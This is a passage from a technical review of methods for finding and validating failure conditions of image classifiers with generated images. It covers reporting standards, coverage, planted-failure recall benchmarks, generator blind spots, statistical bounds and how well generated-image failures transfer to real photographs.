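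Developers can catch a false discovery by looking for images that fit the description of the failure but that the model gets right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve such images deliberately, since most tools fetch more examples like the failures. One of the *VISLIX* experts made a similar check after suspecting that snow caused a car detector's errors. The expert looked through the images and concluded that the detector had trouble with poor visibility and with cars covered by snow or tree branches, so collecting photographs of clean cars on snowy roads would have been wasted effort.

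With a generator or an editor, the tester can change only the suspected cause. This kind of test showed that missing food explained the errors on plates in grass. The tester can also vary the strength of a condition. Dünkel and colleagues train small add-ons to a generator that gradually increase a condition such as snow in one picture, and they record the level at which a classifier first fails. Errors that rise steadily with the snow are better evidence than a single comparison, and the trend test in GH-ESD uses similar reasoning. But strong settings can distort the object until it no longer belongs to its class, so the images at the top of the scale need the most checking.

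A real cause may explain only some of a model's errors, as with the water behind the landbirds that Konforti and colleagues studied. "Landbirds on water" would pass a retest, but a developer who changed only the backgrounds in the training data might still see some of the errors.

### What a report of a failure should include

The fly on a flower comes close to being a well-documented failure. Wiles and colleagues give the prompts, the failure rule, both error rates, the number of images behind each, and a significance test over repeated runs. A reader would still want to know how many captions they tried for flies, and how many of the misclassified images a person had confirmed as flies. A claimed failure should come with at least the following:

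- the target model, the class, the generator or photo collection, and the exact wording of the test and baseline prompts
- the number of conditions and wrong labels that the search tried, including those it dropped, and the rule for choosing the shortlist
- the number of errors and images on each side, counted on fresh images, with a confidence interval for the difference and the rule for when to stop generating
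- the share of misclassified images that people inspected, the share of those that were off-class on each side, and the number of images that any filter removed
- the rule for what counts as an error, and the result under a stricter or more lenient one
- the result of changing only the named condition, along with some images that fit the description and that the model gets right

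## How much of the space of failures a search covers

Retesting a reported failure can show that it is false, but it can't reveal failures that the search missed. Researchers use "coverage" to mean either the share of listed conditions that the search tested or the share of the target model's actual failures that it found. A search can test every listed condition and still miss many of the model's failures, because the list may omit important conditions and the images may not show what the prompts ask for.

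### How many of the listed conditions appear in the images

Metzen and colleagues measured the coverage of a list using 100 kinds of car, each combining one of five colours, five backgrounds and four body types. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that named each of the 100 combinations equally often. If the kinds were evenly spread, each would make up 1% of the images.

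When the prompts named the combinations, every kind made up more than 0.5% of the images, even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. With the plain prompt, the upper end of the interval for the rarest kind was below 0.01% (four images in 40,000), about what one would get if no images of that kind had appeared.

A search that starts from plain pictures can need a very large number of images to find failures on rare kinds of objects. Suppose a kind of car appears in 0.01% of the pictures and the classifier gets a quarter of those wrong. The search would need 40,000 images, on average, to produce one such error, and the captioner would still have to mention the details that identify that kind of car.

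For the count, CLIP labelled each image with a colour, a background and a body type, and its labels matched all three words in the prompt about 89% of the time. Nobody reports checking these labels by eye, and Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the two models might share some mistakes. CLIP was also limited to the listed options, so it would have counted a silver car as white or some other listed colour. These problems could not plausibly explain such a large difference between the two methods, but they make the exact shares less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

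The test was also easy, because generators are good at colours and backgrounds and the list was short enough to try every combination. For longer lists, testers often use combinatorial testing, which leaves out most of the full combinations.

### A failure that nine million images missed

The search by Wiles and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was more likely to label Persian cats as snow leopards against a green background. They later reported that cats walking in snow have a much larger effect, which the search had missed:

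| Prompt | Labelled "snow leopard" | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.00022% | 0.11% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.0032% | 0.64% |
| Persian cat walking in the snow | 0.016% | 8.15% |

The snow leopard label is five times as common in snow as against a green background, but it is still very rare. The last column matters more because it shows that the model gets about one in 12 cats in snow wrong, compared with one in 900 plain cats. The search missed this despite generating 9.1 million plain images.

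The generator probably drew very few cats in snow when the prompt didn't mention snow. By the same reasoning as for flies on flowers, the baseline failure rate of 0.11% means that they made up at most about 1.3% of the plain images. If their share were that high, snow would explain every failure on the plain prompt and the pattern would have been easy to notice, so the true share is probably much lower.

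Anyone who thought of snow could have found this failure with 100 images, which would contain about eight errors. So it makes sense to add a short list of ordinary settings to an open-ended search, even though such a search is meant to avoid needing a list.

### Planting failures to measure recall

The cats show that the search missed something, but not how much. To measure recall, the share of failures that a search finds, researchers need a model whose failures they already know. They usually get one by planting the failures themselves.

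Metzen and colleagues do this without training anything. They start with a classifier that uses CLIP to compare an image with the phrases "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". To make it fail on red vans in forests, they also compare the image with three phrases that mention a red car, a forest background and a van, and keep only the lowest of these three similarities. They multiply the similarities for "car", "truck" and the planted failure by 100 and turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier answers "truck" whenever

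$$p_{\text{truck}}+p_{\text{planted}}>p_{\text{car}}.$$

Keeping the lowest similarity means all three conditions have to be present. Suppose an image of a red van in a forest has similarities of 0.27 to "car", 0.22 to "truck" and at least 0.28 to each planted phrase. The probability of "car" is then at most 27%, and the classifier answers "truck". If the van is blue, the image's similarity to the phrase about a red car might be only 0.24. The probability of "car" then rises to 95%, and the classifier correctly answers "car".

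They made 20 of these classifiers, each built to fail on a different kind of car, and used PromptAttack to rank all 100 kinds by median loss. A perfect search would rank the failing kind first. With 16 images per kind, the rankings were very close to the best they achieved. Smaller samples gave worse rankings.

The generator's version also had a large effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than versions 2 and 2.1, and Metzen and colleagues attribute this to its following prompts more faithfully. Image quality mattered less. Cutting generation to five steps made the images look considerably worse, but the search still worked well. A developer choosing a generator should therefore test how faithfully it follows prompts, rather than assume that a newer one or one with better-looking images will find more failures.

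Each classifier had only one planted failure, and every planted failure was on the list, so the benchmark can't measure whether a tester would have listed the right conditions.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested methods that group a model's errors instead of working from a list. They trained classifiers to detect squares in simple computer-drawn images, and planted one to three failures in each classifier by mislabeling certain kinds of training image, such as those with both a square and a circle. They counted a failure as found if at least 80% of its images fell in groups where at least 80% of the images belonged to that failure.

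They then repeated the test on photographs, with planted failures such as "zebras" and "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. These are the average shares of planted failures that four methods found:

| Method | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even by the looser standard, the best method missed about half of the failures in photographs. Recall fell when a model had more planted failures, and usually also when the failures were more specific. The methods missed many failures because they merged several into one group. Real classifiers probably have more than three failures, and some of these occur only when several conditions are present at once, like the minivan that models mistook for a snowplow. Recall on real classifiers' failures may well be lower than the table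 suggests, although newer methods may do better.

Fixing a failure that a search found could also make one it missed more common. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairing one failure often lowered a model's performance on others.

### Conditions that the generator won't draw

About 1 in 10,000 crayfish is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found a blue one in 9 of 100 images generated from a plain crayfish prompt. A search that starts from these images will find failures on blue crayfish far too easily and have fewer images left for everything else.

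A search can miss failures when its image generator leaves out a group of people. In an example from *MineTheGap* (2025), one of four generators, FLUX.1 Schnell, produced no images of women for the prompt "A photo of a doctor". A search that used only those images couldn't discover whether a classifier fails on female doctors.

Naming the condition solves this only if the generator can draw it. *FailureAtlas* combined 758 objects with 437 attributes and looked for prompts that generators couldn't follow. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, and Flux.1 rarely produced a square camera. A tester who asks for square cameras and gets ordinary ones may record that the classifier classifies square cameras correctly.

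By the paper's count, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84% of the object-attribute pairs it was tested on, and SDXL Turbo on 72%. These figures are probably too high, because the model that checked the images matched human judgments of attributes only about 85% of the time. A pair counted as a failure if its images passed fewer than 80% of the checks, so even a perfect generator would often have scored close to the cut-off.

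Unusual relations between objects are even harder to generate. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, each of the five generators succeeded on between 0% and 7% of the prompts that reversed a normal relation.

Some generators can draw each condition but can't vary the conditions independently. Sarkar built one in which a "rough" drawing style also made objects 30% larger and a "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. The measured effect of style on the model's loss then tripled, while the measured effect of size fell by two-thirds. A tester could try every listed combination of style and size with this generator and never see a rough object at its normal size.

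Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for gaps without writing a list first. They took 10,000 captioned images from the web and had four generators make new images from the same captions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features down into many components of which only a few are active at once, to identify 32,000 visual concepts. For each concept $k$, they compared its average activation in the generated images, $a'_k$, with its average in the real ones, $a_k$:

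$$\delta(k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a'_k-a_k)}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. A concept counts as suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were suppressed, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated.

The gaps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky, which come from other families, were only 0.41 and 0.46. A tester who wants to fill the gaps left by one generator would do better to add one from a different family than another version of the same one. This won't help with everything, because some concepts were suppressed in all four generators, and Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case of a concept that only one exaggerated. All four are well behind current generators.

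Both *FailureAtlas* and Bohacek and colleagues found that image generators tend to do worst on things that are rare in web photographs. Classifiers also tend to do badly on things that were rare in their training data, which often comes from the web too. A search that relies on generated images may therefore work worst on the things that classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

### Weaknesses that the generator and the target model share

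*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators and vision-language models have the same weaknesses. It started from an existing benchmark of paired images that CLIP encodes similarly but that differ in an obvious way, such as the direction a dog is facing. Eleven vision-language models answered questions about the images, and three generators received prompts asking for the same details. A model got credit for a pair only if it got both halves right.

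| Category | Vision-language models | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Position and relations | 52% | 50% |
| Counting | 56% | 47% |
| Orientation | 57% | 51% |
| Viewpoint | 58% | 78% |
| State or condition | 63% | 57% |
| Text | 67% | 38% |
| Physical structure | 69% | 73% |
| Colour and appearance | 75% | 81% |
| Presence of a feature | 80% | 57% |

Basappa and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model often share failures. They do on counting, position and orientation, but across all nine categories the correlation between the two kinds of model is only about 0.33. Some categories are also tiny, with just seven pairs for text. The best generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, got 83% of the pairs right on average, so much of the overlap may disappear as generators improve. However, it still got only 67% on counting.

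A search can miss a failure when the image generator and the target model share a weakness. Suppose a tester asks for six cups and the generator draws five. If the target model miscounts them as six, its answer matches the prompt and it passes. A vision-language model that checks the images could make the same mistake.

Photographs of real signs test reading better than generated images do, because vision-language models read text better than image generators write it. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, the generator Flux got the wording right in 84% of images with about three tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), 40% with ten and none with fifty.

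A search that relies on prompts cannot find failures whose conditions are hard to put into words. Metzen and colleagues suggest giving the generator a layout of the scene instead, as Boreiko and colleagues later did with overhead maps of cars. But spatial failures are hard to find even when the search doesn't rely on words. All four methods that Plumb and colleagues tested were worse at finding failures that depended on whether a square was above the middle of the picture.

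### What a clean result means

When a search finds no errors under a condition, the model may still fail there fairly often. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large } n.$$

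| Images without an error | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model makes no errors on 16 images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 17% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit; the two-sided limit is 21%). The ResNet-50 fails on 8.15% of images of Persian cats in snow, and at that rate a sample of 16 would contain no errors about a quarter of the time. At its 4.11% failure rate on flies on flowers, this would happen about half the time.

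Only images that show the condition count towards $n$. If the tester asked for 16 images of square cameras and only five show one, $n$ is 5 and the limit is 45%.

PromptAttack reports the median loss, which rules out even less. The median can be low even with seven errors in 16 images, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 67%. A developer using PromptAttack's images to declare a condition safe should also count the errors.

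Testing many conditions doesn't make the result for any one of them more certain. If 100 conditions each had a true error rate of 17%, about five of them would show no errors in 16 images each. Pooling the images can also hide a failure. If all 19,680 images in the minivan test had been free of errors, the average error rate over the 1,230 prompts would be below about 0.015%. But a single prompt with an error rate of 17% adds only 0.014 percentage points to that average, so the test could still have missed one.

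These limits also apply only to images like the ones the generator makes. Wiles and colleagues note that such a search could give meaningful guarantees about real use if the generator matched the true distribution of images. The generator does not match it, since 9% of the crayfish it makes are blue.

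## Whether failures on generated images predict failures on real photographs

A generator that makes 9 crayfish in 100 blue can still be useful for testing if a classifier that fails on its images also fails on photographs. Results on generated and real images could match in error rates, in the order of conditions from worst to best, or only in whether a particular failure exists. A match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others. For example, if a classifier's error rate were 10 percentage points higher on photographs under every condition, generated images would give the wrong error rates but the right order.

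### Error rates

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that misclassified less than 1% of plain generated images of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, but 16%, 8% and 18% of ImageNet's photographs of them (8, 4 and 9 errors in 50 images each). The low ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the photographs, about 7%, 2% and 9%, are still well above the error rates on generated images, so chance does not explain the difference.

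However, the two sets of rates may be based on different rules for counting failures. For generated images, Wiles and colleagues counted a failure only if none of the top three labels was the true class or a close relative. They give the rates for photographs in a footnote that doesn't mention a rule. When only the top label counts, the ResNet-50 they trained gets 24% of ImageNet's photographs wrong, so rates of 8% to 18% would be unremarkable under that rule. Faulty labels can also inflate the rates on photographs, and four among the 50 photographs of flies could account for all the errors on that class. Plain flies from this generator are probably easier to classify than real ones, but the difference may be smaller than the two rates suggest.

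The classifier recognised 18 of 30 plain flies from DALL·E 2, an error rate of 40%, compared with 0.48% on Imagen's flies. The DALL·E 2 counts seem to depend on the top label alone, and this stricter rule may explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who had started with DALL·E 2 would have concluded that generated flies are harder to recognise than real ones.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of object against 468 backgrounds, with 47 textures and in 32 materials. CLIP named the object correctly in 94% to 96% of these pictures, compared with 75% of ImageNet's photographs and 67% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions. So CLIP recognized the generated objects more easily than real ones, even in places like a swimming pool. Part of this difference may be specific to CLIP,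 since Stable Diffusion uses the same kind of text encoder.

The final ImageNet-D test set makes generated images look much harder than real photographs because it keeps only pictures that four models all got wrong and that people then confirmed as valid. A CLIP model that was not one of the four gets 22% of them right, compared with 68% on ImageNet. The selection causes that drop, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails under these conditions. When Zhang and colleagues used shared failures to select ImageNet photographs in the same way, the CLIP model got only 11% right. Many of those photographs probably have wrong labels, so the 11% doesn't prove that real failures are harder than generated ones.

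Generated images can also be harder to classify than photographs. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports that the top three labels from the classifier VGG16 included the right class for 83% of real photographs of cats and dogs but only 15% of generated ones. A gap this large is probably due more to unconvincing images than to any weakness of VGG16 that would matter in practice.

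*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces Common-O, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models can identify which objects appear in both of two pictures. The models generally did worse on artificial pictures than on photographs, although the difference was small for the weaker models. A video-game engine rendered the artificial pictures, so the result doesn't directly concern text-to-image generators. The artificial pictures also had stranger backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, so the study can't separate the effect of artificial images from the effect of unusual scenes.

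Better-looking generators may not bring the error rates closer together. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), researchers trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from one generator at a time, then tested it on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs:

| Source of training images | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
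| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 73.0% on the photographs. The paper attributes the high scores on generated images to the classes being easier to tell apart than in real photographs. Target models in a failure search were usually trained on photographs, so the percentages don't apply to them directly. But if newer generators draw each class more uniformly, they will also tend to leave out the awkward examples that make a real test hard.

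### The order of conditions

A tester who only needs to decide which conditions to photograph first can tolerate wrong error rates if the order is right. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DrML, measured this as a comparison for their text method. They used an early version of Stable Diffusion to make images for each slice of three datasets, such as one bird species against one background. They then compared the classifier's performance on these images with its performance on the dataset's own images of the same slice. The Spearman correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical:

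| Generated images per slice | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Suppose scores on generated and real images both follow a bell curve, and a tester collects real photographs for the 10% of slices that score worst on generated images. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.60, about 40% of the chosen slices would also be among the worst 10% on real images. At a correlation of 0.43, about 30% would be. With a random choice, 10% would be, so the generated images help, but most of the slices chosen this way would fall outside that group.

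The true agreement may be better than this, since many Waterbirds slices have only one or two photographs. Increasing the number of generated images per slice from one to 20 made almost no difference on Waterbirds, so too few generated images can't be the main problem there. The generator was far behind current ones, so the comparison is worth repeating with a newer model.

Medical imaging offers a comparison closer to the question a developer would ask. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) examines models that estimate body composition. It reports how strongly their errors correlate with two patient attributes, first on real images and then on generated ones:

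| Model's task | Attribute | Real images | Generated images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat percentage | Body volume | −0.190 | −0.117 | 0.48 |
| Body fat percentage | Body fat percentage | 0.482 | 0.483 | 0.99 |
| Muscle mass percentage | Body volume | −0.469 | −0.407 | 0.47 |
| Muscle mass percentage | Body fat percentage | 0.114 | 0.012 | 0.33 |

The generated images reproduce the two strong relationships well. A tester who used them would correctly conclude that the first model's errors depend on how much body fat the patient has. But the large p-values don't show that the correlations are equal. They are about what a standard test would give for 180 images of each kind, and with so few images, the last pair of correlations could differ by as much as 0.3.

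The paper also compares which of eight patient attributes best predict the error on body fat percentage in real and generated images. The importance of the attributes on the two sets of images has a correlation of 0.993. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because muscle mass accounts for most of the importance in both sets. The correlation would be high even if the importance of the other seven attributes didn't match.

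### The order of models

Developers also use test images to choose between models. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, studied this with eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned 10,400 photographs. Three image generators produced the full set of new images from these captions, and a fourth, which needed much more computation, produced 1,000.

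Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of different designs on the generated pictures and tested them on new generated pictures and on photographs. Networks that made more errors on one also tended to make more on the other. For the best of the four generators, a linear fit on the error rate for generated pictures explained 92% of the variation in the error rate for photographs ($r^2=0.92$).

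This correlation is encouraging for someone who wants to discard the weakest of many models, but it is measured across models, and a failure search needs to rank conditions. It will also tend to be high whenever the group includes both very weak and very strong models, and it holds only within one generator. Across the 13 generators in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the correlation between accuracy on generated images and accuracy on photographs is about −0.45. A higher score on one generator's images than on another's therefore doesn't mean that a model will do better on photographs.

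Odunlami and colleagues also built classifiers whose failures on photographs don't show up in tests on generated pictures. They trained the classifiers on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. Error rates were at most 0.5% on generated pictures but as high as 99.25% on photographs.

The reason is simple. Let $A$ be the set of images that the generator can produce and $\pi$ the share of real photographs outside it. The real error rate is then

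$$\text{err}_{\text{real}}=(1-\pi)\,\text{err}_{\text{real}}(\text{inside }A)+\pi\,\text{err}_{\text{real}}(\text{outside }A).$$

A test on generated images gives no information about the last term. If a tenth of real photographs lie outside $A$, a classifier that makes no errors on generated images could still misclassify all of those photographs, giving it an error rate of 10% on real ones. Generating more images wouldn't reveal this, since they would also come from inside $A$.

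If no kind of image is more than $C$ times as common among real photographs as among generated images, then a model's error rate on real photographs is at most $C$ times its error rate on generated images. With $C=10$, an error rate of 0.5% on generated images would mean a rate of at most 5% on real photographs. But nobody can check this condition for a modern generator. Odunlami and colleagues found that a network could tell photographs from generated pictures with almost perfect accuracy, which suggests that the two sets barely overlap.

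Ordinary classifiers do much better than this worst case, presumably because they give similar answers to similar images and ignore the small traces that distinguish a generated image from a photograph. Odunlami and colleagues say that normal training would almost never produce their bad classifier. They also prove that if the model's scores and the true class probabilities change gradually as the image changes, avoidable errors on photographs can come only from those that are not close enough to any correctly classified generated image.

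People's ability to spot a generated image is also a poor guide to whether failures on it predict failures on real photographs. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists voting as a group told real chest X-rays from generated ones 96.7% of the time. Yet the paper's measure of diagnostic agreement was about the same for both, at 0.55 on real X-rays and 0.59 on generated ones, so an image can look artificial to an expert and still contain what matters for the diagnosis.

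Two studies from late 2026 tested whether models that do better on generated images also do better on real ones. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models that find objects in drone pictures. For road debris, they edited real drone pictures with Nano Banana Pro, and people checked and annotated every result. Four vision-language systems all scored lower on the 200 generated pictures than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both sets.

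For vehicles and pedestrians, however, all four detectors scored higher on the generated pictures, three of the six pairs of detectors changed order, and a different detector scored highest. Zhi and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals for this second comparison, so some of the reversals could be chance. The pictures also differed in content. The generated ones showed scenes such as illegal fishing and street vending, while the real ones came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures. They also found that small objects were too rare in the generated pictures. For road debris, the order may have held because they matched the scenes, but the two tests also used different generators and different models.

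In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions about driving videos. Some videos had artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog, and others were real recordings of these conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 by about 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points under all four artificial conditions, but worse under all four real ones.

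Such a consistent reversal is a good reason not to pick a driving model from artificial weather alone. But the artificial weather may not have caused the reversal, because the videos and questions also differed. He and colleagues had a clear-weather version of every video with artificial weather but none for the real recordings, so they can't tell whether Cosmos-Reason2 performs better in real rain or would have done better on those videos in any weather.

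### Whether a reported failure recurs

To test whether failures such as misclassifying flies on flowers also occur in real photographs, Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs from each of four Google searches: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees in none of the "fly" photographs and two of the "fly on flower" photographs. It mistook crayfish for chainlink fences in none of the "crayfish" photographs and four of the "crayfish in net" photographs. They concluded that the failures extend to real photographs.

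The counts are weak evidence for that. Suppose the flower makes no difference, so that the two "bee" errors could have fallen on any of the 60 photographs. The chance that both fall on the 30 with flowers is

$$\frac{30}{60}\times\frac{29}{59}\approx 0.25.$$

An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.49. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. These are the results for the photographs and for 30 images per prompt from two other generators:

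| Source | What was counted | Without the condition | With the condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Image Search | Fly called "bee" | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| | Crayfish called "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| DALL·E 2 | Fly called "bee" | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| | Crayfish called "chainlink fence" | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Failures on flies | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
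| | Failures on crayfish | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0.002 |

The fly result clearly holds on images from DALL·E 2, and the crayfish result on images from Stable Diffusion. But both generators were trained on pictures and captions from the web, as Imagen was, so they may share its biases. Agreement between generators makes it less likely that the failures are caused by something peculiar to one generator, but it can't replace tests on real photographs.

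With 30 photographs of each kind and no errors on the plain ones, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six errors under the condition. The Google check could therefore have confirmed only a failure that affects about a fifth of the photographs or more. On generated images, the "bee" error affected less than 1% of flies on flowers, so a check this small was unlikely to confirm it. If anything, two errors in 30 suggest a higher rate on real photographs, although the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%.

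Wiles and colleagues also ran a larger check that gets less attention. For each of their 36 additional pairs of true and wrong labels, they downloaded the first 100 Google images with and without the condition and tested five ResNet-50s. In six pairs, the wrong label appeared. These are four of them:

| Class and wrong label | Condition | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "hummingbird" | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
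| African chameleon, "agama" | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, "submarine" | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter, "candle" | with a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

All four error rates also rose on photographs, but the generated images predicted the size of the increase poorly. Lighters with a flame were classified as candles 42% of the time in generated images and less than 3% of the time in photographs. The ratios were also much smaller on photographs. Flying made the robin error about 2,300 times as common in generated images but only nine times as common in photographs, because photographs of robins sometimes cause the error even when the bird isn't flying. The absolute increases were much closer, at 7 percentage points for generated robins and 9 for real ones.

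One photograph that all five networks get wrong changes these rates by about one percentage point, so the result for lighters amounts to roughly two photographs. Only the robin result is hard to explain by chance. An increase from 1 error in 100 photographs to 10 has a p-value of about 0.01, but the robin result is the most striking of 36 comparisons.

In the other 30 pairs, the wrong label never appeared, with or without the condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is plausible for most of these pairs, but eight had error rates above 5% on generated images. Even at 5%, a sample of 100 photographs would contain no such error only 0.6% of the time. White envelopes with a red dot were labelled as ping-pong balls in 75% of generated images, so 100 matching photographs should have produced dozens of errors. Either the photographs didn't show the condition,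 which nobody seems to have checked, or these failures are much rarer on real photographs.

The snowplow failure has stronger support from photographs. Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs in LAION-5B that matched "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", and kept 16 after filtering them by hand. The classifiers labeled between 6 and 8 of the 16 as snowplows. That rate is high, but the study had no matched baseline, such as photographs of the same kind of minivan on a dry road, so the result doesn't show which of the conditions matters.

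The photographs also undermine the comparison between classifiers. On generated images from this prompt, VGG16 made the snowplow error 25% of the time and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. On the 16 photographs, VGG16 made it 8 times and ConvNeXt-B 6 times. Six errors in 16 would be practically impossible if ConvNeXt-B's real error rate were 1%. A developer who chose ConvNeXt-B for its low error rate on generated images would, judging by these photographs, still have the same problem. The hand filtering may have favoured unusual pictures, so the exact rates are uncertain.

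Driving researchers have found many failures on generated images but have rarely checked whether these predict failures on real photographs. Zarei and colleagues found that 6.58% of their generated car pictures caused a detector to fail. Pictures that caused failures were about as similar to the original photograph of the car as pictures that didn't, so strange-looking cars probably weren't the main cause. But the researchers compared the images only with that one photograph and didn't test the detector on real cars in the same surroundings. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that several studies reported unrealistic or flawed images. In one case, it suggests that realistic training images were probably scarce for the rare conditions, which are the ones testers most want to generate.

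Training experiments give some indirect evidence that failures on generated images have something in common with failures on real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and generated images with conditions such as snow, and it improved on real images with similar changes. In the tests by He and colleagues, training on artificial weather raised a model's accuracy on real recordings from 76.7% to 81.1%. The artificial images must therefore contain some useful information about real conditions. But almost any extra variety in training can help a model, and Zhi and colleagues warn that images can be useful for training without being valid for testing.

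### A sound validation study

None of these studies directly tests whether a failure search on generated images finds conditions that also cause failures on real photographs. To test this, researchers would have to choose the conditions before seeing any photographs and include some that the search passed. Suppose they test 20 conditions that the search flagged as failures and 20 that it passed, and 12 of the flagged ones cause failures on photographs. The search is informative if only 2 of the passed conditions also do, but hardly better than picking conditions at random if 11 do. A study that photographs only the flagged conditions can't distinguish these cases.

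Testing a random sample of the passed conditions on photographs also helps estimate how many failures the search missed. If the search passed 1,200 conditions and 2 of a random 20 cause failures on photographs, it probably missed about 120 failures. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15 to 380, but none of these studies provides even a rough estimate.

The photographs should come in matched pairs. A researcher could photograph a crayfish in a net, remove the net, and photograph it again from the same position. Vendrow and colleagues did something similar with real plates when they varied the food and the grass independently. Researchers can't arrange fog like this, but they can film the same road from a car on a clear day and a foggy one. People who don't know the model's predictions should confirm that each photograph shows the object and the condition. CLIP search is a poor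 way to choose the photographs because it favours clear, typical views.

Pairs also make the test more sensitive, because differences between individual animals or roads cancel out. Only the pairs with one right and one wrong prediction matter. Suppose the model fails only on the image with the net in 12 pairs and only on the image without it in 2. If the net had no effect, the failure in each of these 14 pairs would be equally likely to be on either image, and a split at least this uneven would happen 1.3% of the time.

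The necessary number of photographs depends on the two error rates. For separate photographs rather than pairs, let $p_0$ be the error rate without the condition and $p_1$ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of photographs of each kind is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

| Error rate without the condition | Error rate with the condition | Photographs of each kind |
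|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 50 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| Almost 0% | 0.72% (the "bee" error) | 1,100 |

By this standard, the Google check of flies on flowers was more than 35 times too small, if the failure rate on real photographs is the same as on generated images.

Researchers need to count errors by the same rule on generated and real images and use the same kind of baseline for both. They should also measure the error rates of shortlisted conditions again on newly generated images, because selecting conditions for their high error rates favors those whose rates were overestimated by chance. Otherwise, the failures would appear to shrink on photographs even if the generator were perfect.

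To compare how conditions rank on generated images and real photographs, the study needs many conditions. If it measures a correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9 with ten conditions, or from about 0.35 to 0.77 with 40. The study should draw these conditions at random from the full set. If half of them come from the flagged list, very good and very bad conditions are over-represented, and the correlation looks higher than it is across the full set.

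For the final comparison, researchers could use a scheme that Zhi and colleagues applied to pairs of models. A condition's effect is preserved if its confidence intervals on generated and real images are both above zero or both below it, reversed if one is above and the other below, and unresolved if either includes zero. The unresolved category would prevent a result like zero errors against two from counting as a confirmation.

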